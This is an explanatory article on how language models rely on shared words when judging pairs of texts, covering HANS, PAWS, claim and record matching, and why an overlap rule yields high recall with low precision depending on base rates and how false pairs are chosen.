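# Reliance on word overlap in instruction-tuned language models, and why it produces high recall with low precision

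## Judging pairs of texts, and what a shortcut is

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of the work people now give these models is comparing two texts. For example, a fact-checker wants to know whether an old article already settles a new claim, and a search company wants to know whether a page answers a query. In these pairwise judgements, the model reads two texts and decides whether a stated relation holds between them.

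Models can get such judgements wrong in a characteristic way. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, give this pair as an example:

> The actor was encouraged by the lawyer.
>
> The actor encouraged the lawyer.

Every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the second does not follow, because in the first the lawyer does the encouraging. A model that relies on shared words will still answer that it follows. Overlap reliance means answering yes because two texts share words, regardless of what they mean. This habit is easy to miss because it often gives the right answer. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" does imply that the actor advised the lawyer, and the words match just as well.

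### The tasks

The opening pair, about the actor and the lawyer, is an example of natural language inference (NLI), in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. In an example from *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022), "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside". Most NLI datasets have three labels: entailment, contradiction (the hypothesis is false if the premise is true) and neutral (the premise leaves the matter open). The opening pair is hard to label as either contradiction or neutral. The actor may have encouraged the lawyer too, which points to neutral, but a reader would normally take the premise to suggest that the actor did not. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, ran into this problem when they built HANS, a test set of such pairs, and merged the two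 labels into "non-entailment", which leaves a yes-or-no question.

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" as an example of a pair with the same meaning.

In relevance labelling, the two texts are a search query and a passage, and the labeller judges whether the passage helps someone who typed the query. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) used a four-point scale, from 0 for a passage that has nothing to do with the query to 3 for one that contains the exact answer. For a yes-or-no label, they counted 2 and 3 as relevant. A passage that is on the topic but doesn't answer the query scores 1, so it counts as not relevant. Their subtitle includes the query "best café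 near me", so the paper contains all four words of that query but doesn't help someone looking for a café.

Claim matching means deciding whether one fact-check would settle both of two claims. *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025) gives the example of "the sky is blue" and "the sky is red", which match although neither entails the other. Record matching means deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. A shop's listings "Acme kettle 1.5 litre white" and "Acme kettle 1.5 litre black" differ by only one word but describe different products.

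The right answer therefore depends on the relation being judged as well as on the texts. For the two claims about the sky, the answer is yes for claim matching and no for NLI. In practice, the prompts for the two tasks may differ in only one line. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga gave models the same claim pairs with several prompts, including "Do A and B express the same meaning?" and "Suppose A. Can we infer that B?"

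### Measuring word overlap

Word overlap is the share of the words of one text that also occur in the other. For a text B compared with a text A:

word overlap = (words of B that also occur in A) ÷ (all words of B)

Rajaee and colleagues write this as |h ∩ p| / |h|, where h is the hypothesis and p is the premise. In the opening pair, B has five words (the, actor, encouraged, the, lawyer) and all five occur in A, so the overlap is 5/5, or 1. The result depends on which sentence is B. If the two are swapped, "was" and "by" have no match and the overlap is 5/7, about 0.71. In relevance labelling, the query normally takes the place of B, since a long passage will always contain many words that the query lacks. Some researchers count tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads, and some use other formulas. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compare the word counts of the two sentences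 as vectors. All these measures ignore word order.

The table applies the formula to the opening pair and to examples from Rajaee and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues.

| Text A | Text B | Overlap | Relation | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. | The actor encouraged the lawyer. | 5/5 = 1.00 | B follows from A | No |
| A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill. | A little kid in blue sledding. | 6/6 = 1.00 | B follows from A | Yes |
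| Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball. | Two women in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball. | 11/12 = 0.92 | B follows from A | No |
| A couple sits in the grass. | People are outside. | 0/3 = 0.00 | B follows from A | Yes |
| Flights from New York to Florida | Flights from Florida to New York | 6/6 = 1.00 | Same meaning | No |
| Flights from New York to Florida | Flights to Florida from NYC | 4/5 = 0.80 | Same meaning | Yes |

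In the two rows about flights, the false paraphrase has the higher overlap. Such a pair, which shares most of its words but lacks the relation asked about, is a high-overlap negative. No cut-off on the overlap score can separate such pairs from the positive ones. McCoy and colleagues show why with two premises made of the same words, "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge". The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" has an overlap of 1 with both but follows only from the first.

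McCoy and colleagues also define two stricter forms of the rule. Under the subsequence form, the model outputs yes only if the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the run "the actor danced", but the doctor danced, not the actor. Under the constituent form, the run must also be a complete grammatical unit, meaning a whole branch of the premise's parse tree. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the complete clause "the artist slept" without asserting it. Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence has full word overlap.

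A model may handle one form and fail on another. When Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, without examples in the prompt, it correctly judged 100% of the false pairs that had only the words in common, 80.0% of those built on a constituent, and 73.5% of those built on a subsequence. Although GPT-4's successors have long overtaken it, these 2024 results show that passing the simplest test doesn't mean a model will pass the others.

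### Prompts, training and error rates

A model gains most of its knowledge of language in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. For years, researchers then fine-tuned the model on a single task, often with hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. Instruction tuning instead trains it on many tasks, each phrased as a request, so that it learns to follow requests in general, including requests for tasks it was not trained on. *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes instruction tuning from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which comes later. In that stage, a second model trained on people's ratings scores the first model's answers, and the first model learns to produce answers that score higher. Commercial chat models have usually been through both stages, so it is hard to tell which one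 a behaviour comes from.

In few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the new pair, and the model continues the pattern. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga used ten examples, five matching pairs and five non-matching ones, in mixed order. The examples show the model the form of the answer and the meaning of the question, and they may also show it unintended regularities. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

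Four quantities describe how a model does on yes-or-no judgements. Recall is the share of true cases that the model labels yes. Precision is the share of its yes answers that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of false cases that it labels yes, and the base rate is the share of all pairs that are true. "True" usually means that a person judged the case to be true. In relevance labelling, for example, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) defines a false positive as a passage that the model judged relevant and the human assessor did not.

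Yuan and colleagues tested LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a small open model from 2023, on pairs like the opening one, half of them true, with no examples in the prompt. It classified 99.0% of the true pairs correctly (its recall) but only 42.2% of the false ones, a false-positive rate of 57.8%. Out of a hundred pairs of each kind, it would accept 99 true ones and about 58 false ones, a precision of roughly 63%. GPT-4 had a recall of 96.7% and no false positives on the same kind of pairs.

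The smaller model's figures suggest that it relies on word overlap, but they do not establish it. All the pairs in that test have full overlap, so a model with a yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes whether or not the texts share words, could produce the same figures. Distinguishing yes-bias from overlap reliance also requires false pairs with little overlap.

### The intended rule and the learned rule

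Reliance on word overlap is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as real use. The paper's simplest demonstration is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters move the shapes to other corners, its accuracy falls to chance, because it has learned location instead of the intended feature, shape.

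At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A model using any of these rules would pass a test set drawn from the same source as the training set. Distinguishing the rules requires pictures for which they give different answers, such as one with a star in a corner where the training pictures had moons. For pairs of texts, high-overlap negatives serve this purpose. The intended rule for NLI is to say yes if the hypothesis follows from the premise, while the shortcut is to say yes if the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The two rules give different answers for the opening pair.

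Many test sets contain few such pairs. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga made the negatives for their claim-matching test by pairing each claim with a fact-checked claim that belonged to a different claim. Two claims paired this way probably share few content words. Their best result was an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 97.2%, from Gemini-1.5-flash. A model that understands claims would get this score, but a model that matched words might come close.

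Geirhos and colleagues add that the people who set a task decide which rule counts as intended. This matters for word overlap because shared words are real evidence, since texts on the same subject do mostly share words. They give the example of image classifiers that learn to recognise cows partly by the grass. Cows do mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that relies on it fails only when a cow appears somewhere else, such as on a beach. The mistake is to let shared words decide the answer when the rest of the sentence overrules them.

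Surveys and test suites list several other shortcuts besides overlap. A negation word such as "not" or "never" can push a model towards "contradiction", whereas overlap pushes it towards "entailment". Sun and colleagues give the pair "No, indeed, said Cynthia" and "Certainly not, said Cynthia", which mean the same but which a model relying on negation would label a contradiction. Position and style can also be shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues tested position by adding phrases like "and red is red" at different places in sentences to see whether the answer changed, and tested style by rewriting the premises in the English of the Bible. A model's reliance on one shortcut is a poor guide to its reliance on another. GPT-4 made no mistakes on false pairs with shared words, but its score on ordinary NLI items fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when Yuan and colleagues added a tautology such as "and green is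 not red" to the hypothesis.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, sort shortcuts by origin. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences a model has regardless of the examples in the prompt, such as a standing preference for one label, which includes yes-bias. Acquired shortcuts come from the examples. They class word overlap as acquired and note that it can arise only in tasks with two texts to compare. But the habit must at least partly predate the prompt, because Sun and colleagues found that ChatGPT, with no examples in the prompt, scored 26 points lower on false high-overlap pairs than on true ones.

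Newer models still use surface cues. For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) wrote new NLI items that none of their eight models could have seen. Some were in the style of MNLI, a widely used dataset whose hypotheses contain giveaway words, and others avoided the best-known giveaways. When all the nouns were deleted, every model kept more of its above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). With the text intact, the models got 93–98% of the items without those giveaways right, so a model can evidently draw an inference and still benefit from a cue when there is one. The cues in this experiment were only in the hypothesis. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test word overlap, but they name it as a possible explanation for some of what they could not account for.

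In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied how shared words affect the vectors that models use to represent sentences internally. They compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that had many of the same words but a different meaning, and checked whether the paraphrase's vector was closer. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the distractor was closer in a share of cases at every depth of the network, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Models trained specifically to measure similarity did almost perfectly when the distractor named a different entity, but much worse when only an attribute or a relation had changed, such as who did something to whom. These tests measured distances between vectors, and a model can still answer correctly when the distractor's vector is closer.

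## Why an overlap rule gives high recall and low precision

The errors that overlap reliance causes are easier to see if we write it as an explicit rule: label a pair yes if its word overlap is at least some threshold t, and no otherwise. No language model follows this rule exactly, but shared words still greatly influence models' answers. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), for example, query words that appeared in the passage strongly affected a model's relevance label. The more a model's answers depend on shared words, the more its errors will resemble the rule's.

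### The formula

For this rule, the recall R and the false-positive rate F depend only on how many pairs of each kind reach the threshold:

R = P(overlap ≥ t | true)

F = P(overlap ≥ t | false)

Let π be the base rate. Out of N pairs, πN are true, and the rule labels πN × R of them yes. The other (1 − π)N are false, and the rule labels (1 − π)N × F of them yes. Dividing the correct yes answers by all the yes answers gives the precision, and N cancels:

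precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The formula holds for any yes-or-no classifier. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive it from Bayes' theorem and point out that R and F do not depend on the base rate, while precision does. It is sometimes easier to use in the form of odds:

correct yes answers ÷ wrong yes answers = π/(1 − π) × R/F

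Recall depends only on the true pairs, so adding, removing or replacing false pairs can change precision but not recall. An overlap rule has high recall when true pairs share most of their words, and low precision when many of the false pairs do too.

### One rule, two sets of false pairs

In an invented test set of 1,000 pairs, 100 are true, and 95 of those reach the threshold. The tester can get the 900 false pairs by combining texts at random or by keeping the false pairs from a keyword search.

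| | Random false pairs | False pairs from a keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| True pairs labelled yes | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| False pairs labelled yes | 45 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Recall (R) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate (F) | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| R/F | 19 | 1.6 |
| Precision | 95/140 = 0.68 | 95/635 = 0.15 |

Two random texts seldom share many words, so high overlap is strong evidence that they are related. But the keyword search chose its results because they share words with the query, so checking them for shared words again mostly repeats the search.

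Both test sets could come from the same collection. Suppose it holds the 100 true pairs and 10,800 false ones, and that 95 of the true pairs and 540 (5%) of the false ones reach the threshold. The rule's precision on the whole collection is then 95/635, or 0.15. If a keyword search removes 9,900 false pairs that are all below the threshold, the 900 left include all 540 that reach it, so the precision is still 0.15. A random twelfth of the false pairs is also 900, but only 45 of those reach the threshold, so the random test set gives a misleadingly high precision of 0.68 for this collection.

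Record matching requires some preselection because there are too many pairs to compare them all. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) uses a register of US government suppliers with 114,230 entries, which makes about 6.5 billion pairs. A step called blocking proposes far fewer candidate pairs, usually ones that share a word or a run of characters. One simple version, token blocking, proposes every pair that shares at least one word.

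Efthymiou, Stefanidis and Christophides (2020), in *Benchmarking Blocking Algorithms for Web Entities*, illustrate token blocking with seven short descriptions of landmarks and people. Of the 21 possible pairs, 13 share at least one word, but only two are true matches, one for the Eiffel Tower and one for the Statue of Liberty. A rule that matches any pair sharing a word would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/13, or about 0.15. One of its false matches would pair the Eiffel Tower with a person called Joan Tower.

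False pairs that survive blocking look like matches. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, both named Khalid Mehmood. Their national ID numbers and fathers' names show that they are different people. The matching program that OpenSanctions, a publisher of sanctions data, had used in production scored the pair 0.98 out of 1. That program is a statistical formula with 18 features, including token overlap, not a language model. Its false-positive rate, calculated from the paper's error counts, was about 0.62, close to the invented 0.60 above.

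Gupta measured how the choice of false pairs affects a pure overlap rule for deciding whether two suppliers belong to the same corporate family. The rule divided the number of distinctive words that two names share by the number that occur in either. It labelled as matches none of the random false pairs, 2.2% of those that blocking would select, and 3.6% of those that share a distinctive word. The rates are low partly because Gupta had tuned the threshold for the best F1, which made the rule fairly strict.

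Deliberately hard test sets push F even closer to 1. Zhang and colleagues made many of the false pairs in PAWS by swapping words within a sentence, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Some of their material came from Quora Question Pairs, a collection of 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. A simple model that compares the words and adjacent word pairs of two questions was right on 83.2% of the ordinary Quora pairs but only 29.0% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. According to *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022), 28.2% of the pairs in that PAWS test set are true, so answering yes every time would have done almost as well. Adding PAWS examples to the simple model's training data raised its score by only one point.

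A test set like PAWS can show that a model relies on word overlap, but not how often this matters in practice. Only about 1,000 of the ordinary Quora pairs consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. For someone merging duplicate questions on Quora, then, sharing all the same words is quite good evidence that two questions are duplicates.

### The base rate

Even a small F can make precision low when true pairs are rare. If the rule has R = 0.95 and F = 0.05, its precision is 0.68 when 10% of pairs are true and 0.16 when 1% are.

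In many real collections, true pairs are far rarer than that. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) formed all possible pairs from a set of Quora questions and found that about one in 190,000 was a paraphrase. The leading models then had F1 scores of up to 80.2% on the usual, roughly balanced test pairs. On all possible pairs, the best precision was 3.5% when the cut-off was set so that a model found 20% of the paraphrases. By the formula, this corresponds to a false-positive rate of only about 3 in 100,000.

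Word overlap isn't the only cause of that result. The models also confidently matched questions that have little to do with each other, such as "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" and "How do I solve puberty problem?" Mussmann and colleagues blame the training data, in which nearly all the non-matching pairs were on similar topics.

The formula also applies to current models and to tasks unrelated to overlap. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check reference lists for made-up entries. If 2% of the entries are made up, only about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent checker, are correct. Its R/F is therefore about 9, and its precision would be roughly 90% if half the entries were made up.

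Brabec and colleagues conclude that a test set doesn't need the same base rate as real use. A tester can measure R and F on any convenient mix, then calculate the precision for the expected base rate. This method is sound if the false pairs in the test resemble those in use, as Brabec and colleagues assume in their model. Preselection violates that assumption, so for a system that will only judge search results, an F of 0.05 measured on random pairs is the wrong value for the formula, even with the right base rate.

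Preselection also raises the base rate, because it discards mostly false pairs. In the collection of 10,900 pairs above, the keyword search raised the base rate from 0.9% to 10%, but it also raised F from 0.05 to 0.60, so precision stayed the same. Someone comparing the two test sets by base rate alone would expect much higher precision after the search.

### How accuracy and F1 can hide the fault

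The table gives common summary scores for the 1,000 invented pairs. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and balanced accuracy is the average of R and 1 − F. The last row is for a model that always answers yes, so R = F = 1 and the formula reduces to precision = π.

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule, random false pairs | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
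| Overlap rule, false pairs from search | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Always yes | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With random false pairs, the overlap rule is 95% accurate, mostly because it correctly rejects the 855 false pairs that have little overlap. This requires no understanding of the texts. If only one pair in a hundred were true, the rule would still be 95% accurate, but five out of six of its yes answers would be wrong.

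F1 ignores correctly rejected pairs, so easy negatives don't inflate it in this way, but it rewards yes answers when most pairs are true. For a model that always answers yes, F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In Smith and colleagues' data, 76.9% of the pairs are true, so always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.870. A third of their pairs are true by construction, because they are secondary records that the system merges automatically whenever two people or organisations match. The old matching program had a false-positive rate of 0.62, a recall of 0.99, a precision of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.91. At a base rate of 10%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.15.

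Tuning for F1 can even produce high recall with low precision. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every example the same score, and so has no information, labelling everything positive maximises its expected F1. Brabec and colleagues show that the base rate can also change which of two classifiers has the higher F1. A ranking by precision is more stable because it depends only on R/F, the ratio of recall to false positive rate.

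Some well-known test sets are so easy that a plain overlap rule does well on them. In *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms*, Papadakis, Christen and Kirielle (2023) scored each pair in 13 established record-matching datasets by the words the two records share. They then tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and kept the one with the best F1. The best F1 was above 0.8 on six of the 13 datasets, and above 0.9 on three of those. They chose the thresholds using all the labels, including those of the test pairs, so these figures are upper limits for such a rule. Still, a model could get a high score on those datasets by matching words. Papadakis and colleagues explain that loose blocking leaves many dissimilar false pairs, which are easy to reject, while strict blocking leaves mostly similar ones. Most of the datasets come with no record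 of which blocking method their makers used.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing between language models that act as judges, because it doesn't depend on the base rate and gives both classes equal weight. It would expose the always-yes model, which scores 0.50 on any data. But it depends on F, and therefore on where the false pairs come from. The overlap rule scores 0.95 on one version of the invented test set and 0.68 on the other. Reporting R and F separately, and stating how the testers chose the false pairs, avoids most of these problems.

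### Moving the threshold

Making the rule stricter by raising t never increases R or F, but it can raise or lower precision. Precision rises if true pairs make up a smaller share of the newly rejected pairs than of all the pairs the rule accepted before, and falls if they make up a larger share.

The next table uses a threshold of 0.5 for the invented example, and its numbers for the stricter thresholds are also invented.

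| t | True pairs labelled yes | Random false pairs labelled yes | Precision | False pairs from search labelled yes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 900 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 45 | 0.68 | 540 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 3 | 0.95 | 270 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 180 | 0.10 |

At t = 0 every pair passes, so the rule always answers yes. With random false pairs, a stricter threshold raises precision and lowers recall, as usual. With false pairs from the search, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 loses 35 true pairs and adds almost no precision. Raising it to 1 lowers precision, because the remaining false pairs are made of the same words. In general, precision at the strictest threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the base rate and on how many true and false cases have the highest scores, according to *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic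 and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025).

Users can't read an overlap threshold directly from a language model, but they may be able to infer one from its errors. Rajaee and colleagues grouped NLI pairs by overlap and tested a fine-tuned version of BERT, a Google model from 2018. At full overlap, it did almost perfectly on entailed pairs and poorly on non-entailed pairs. When overlap was between 0.8 and 1, they found no notable bias. The model behaved as if its threshold t were 1, so a test using only pairs with high but incomplete overlap would have missed the problem.

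If every pair in a test has full overlap, changing the threshold t does not change the rule's answers. HANS comes close to this, since all its pairs have high overlap. Its two labels are balanced, as *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) points out, so the overlap rule's precision on HANS is 0.5, the same as always answering yes.

### When recall is low instead

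High recall with low precision depends on the data as well as the rule. Recall was high in the example because of the assumption that 95 of the 100 true pairs reach the threshold. If people had described the same things in different words and only 40 true pairs reached it, the same rule with the same t would have a recall of 0.40. Its precision would be 40/85, or 0.47, with random false pairs and 40/580, or 0.07, with false pairs from the search.

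Gupta's overlap rule had the opposite pattern. Its precision was 91.8%, but its recall depended on the names. It found 99.2% of the true pairs with identical names, 43.5% of those with different names that share a distinctive word, and none of those without a shared distinctive word, such as Aerojet Rocketdyne and its owner L3Harris Technologies. Even a model that understood every word in those two names would need outside knowledge to tell who owns whom.

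Rajaee and colleagues found the same reversal in BERT and call it reverse bias. When overlap was above 0 but below 0.2, the model got 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. If there were equal numbers of each, recall would be about 56% and precision about 94%. Relying on shared words as evidence of entailment can apparently lead a model to treat low overlap as evidence against it.

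In an early study of full-text search, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron tested a system that held about 350,000 pages and found that it retrieved less than 20% of the documents relevant to a search. Salton (1986) reports the system's average recall as 0.20 and its average precision as about 0.75 over 40 searches. Such low recall can occur because relevant documents use different words from the query, or because the query requires too many exact words, which amounts to a high t. The averages alone can't distinguish between these causes.

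Preselection can also hide low recall. If blocking or keyword search has already removed the true pairs that share few words, most of the true pairs the model judges will have high overlap, and its measured recall will be high. Gupta combined seven blocking methods, including one that compares sentence vectors and one that uses addresses instead of names. Together they selected 76.2% of the true links in the register as candidates, but only 6.8% of those between names with no distinctive word in common. A model that judged every candidate correctly would have a measured recall of 100% but miss almost a quarter of the true links.

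## How models come to treat shared words as evidence

A model trained on labelled pairs learns whatever helps it predict the labels, and shared words help in ordinary NLI data. McCoy and colleagues searched the training set of MNLI (MultiNLI) for pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The overlap rule labels all such pairs as entailment, and McCoy and colleagues counted how often that label is right. They did the same for the two stricter forms of the rule.

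| What the premise contains | Rule is right | Rule is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis's words | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| The hypothesis as an unbroken run | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| The hypothesis as a grammatical unit | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. The 2,419 pairs with full overlap make up 0.6% of the 392,702 training pairs. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for giving the right label a low probability. A model that labels every full-overlap pair as entailment mislabels 261 of them, about one in 1,500 of all training pairs, so learning the exceptions would hardly lower its loss.

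Even those 261 pairs are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model can keep the overlap rule and still get these right by answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 exceptions, including "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

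MNLI draws on several genres of text, so McCoy and colleagues doubt that the imbalance comes from any one of them. They suspect that it would appear in any NLI dataset written by crowd workers. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, still has a milder imbalance after filtering to reduce such cues. It measures overlap as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number that occur in either. The average is 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral pairs. Guessing the label from overlap alone, with the highest overlap meaning entailment and the lowest meaning neutral, was right for 54% of the main test set and 40% of a harder subset, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among three equally common labels.

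### What HANS showed in 2019

These counts show what a model could learn from the data. To test what models had learned, McCoy and colleagues needed far more pairs on which the overlap rule fails than the 261 in MNLI, so they generated HANS from templates. One template pairs the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" with a hypothesis made from the second noun and the verb, as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

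Each of the three forms of the rule has five templates that produce entailed pairs and five that produce non-entailed pairs. Each template yielded 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. The three groups of pairs do not overlap. For example, in the group for plain word overlap, the hypothesis never appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words, so a model's score on that group reflects only the broadest form of the rule.

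Two further controls rule out other explanations. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly in any order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the templates require. A model that fails on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" has therefore had the chance to learn that "believed" can introduce a whole clause.

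They then trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order. ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN follows the sentence's parse tree. The fourth model, BERT, was pretrained on a large body of text before being fine-tuned on MNLI. The table shows the share of pairs each model labelled correctly.

| Pairs | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
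|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI test set | 72% | 77% | 67% | 84% |
| HANS, entailed: shared words only | 99% | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| HANS, entailed: unbroken run | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| HANS, entailed: grammatical unit | 97% | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| HANS, not entailed: shared words only | 1% | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| HANS, not entailed: unbroken run | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| HANS, not entailed: grammatical unit | 3% | 1% | 11% | 16% |

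All four models answered yes to nearly every pair in HANS. BERT, the best of them, had a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 0.88. Since half the pairs are true, its precision was about 0.53, barely above the 0.50 it would get by answering yes every time. A general bias toward yes doesn't explain this result, because a model that answered yes to every pair could not have scored 84% on MNLI. But HANS has no low-overlap pairs, so its results alone can't show that overlap triggers the yes answers.

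BERT's few successes were uneven. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but none of the pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It also rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from inside a clause with "if" or "unless", but none taken from the main clause.

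People also find HANS fairly hard, but their mistakes differ from the models'. McCoy and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge some of the pairs and excluded everyone who got a control question wrong, which left 95 of the 200 workers. Those 95 were right 76% of the time, compared with the 92% that other researchers had measured for crowd workers on MNLI. Three linguists who didn't know the test averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on the entailed pairs (75%) and the non-entailed ones (77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from an overlap rule.

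Some of the sentences do mislead human readers. In an older psychology experiment, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some answered yes when asked whether Jerry played the violin.

### Is the cause the data or the model?

The DA model can't distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge" because it ignores word order. This doesn't explain BERT's errors on such pairs. Other researchers had found that BERT does well on subject–verb agreement, which requires at least distinguishing a verb's subject from its object. BERT very probably had the information it needed to reject the swapped pairs, but its training on MNLI hadn't taught it that this information matters for entailment.

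McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then got essentially everything in HANS right, and its MNLI score didn't drop. ESIM did just as well. DA reached only 26% on the non-entailed pairs with plain word overlap, as expected of a model that can't represent word order.

A model could do this by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also left some templates out of the extra training data and tested the models on those. BERT did well on some of them, but on others it had only replaced one crude rule with another. When the extra data contained passive premises that don't entail their hypotheses but none that do, BERT's accuracy on the entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because it had learned to answer "no" whenever the premise was passive.

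The full set of extra data also improved BERT's accuracy on a separate set of comparisons with reordered words, built by other researchers. Accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the short non-entailed pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones. So the training data are a large part of the cause, but correcting them for particular sentence forms doesn't reliably teach the general rule.

### Fine-tuning through prompts

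Two later studies tested whether a model would avoid the shortcut if it learned from far fewer labelled pairs. Both fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter successor to BERT, using a method then called prompt-based fine-tuning. This method turns each pair into a sentence with a gap, such as "The actors that danced saw the author? ___, the actors saw the author." The model fills the gap with "yes", "maybe" or "no", which stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction. RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in pretraining, so it can attempt the task before any fine-tuning and needs few examples to improve.

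Both studies use the term "few-shot" for this, which is confusing today because the labelled pairs change the model's weights, unlike the examples in few-shot prompting. These results therefore can't be carried over to few-shot prompting.

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random samples of each size. They did this for MNLI, for SNLI (an older NLI dataset in the same format) and for Quora question pairs. They tested each model on ordinary data and on a matching set with counter-examples to the overlap rule. For SNLI, the matching set was the Scramble Test, the same reordered comparisons that McCoy and colleagues used. The table gives the scores without fine-tuning and the median scores after fine-tuning on 512 examples per label.

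| Training data | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | Counter-example test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| Quora | 35.4 | 82.1 | PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 |

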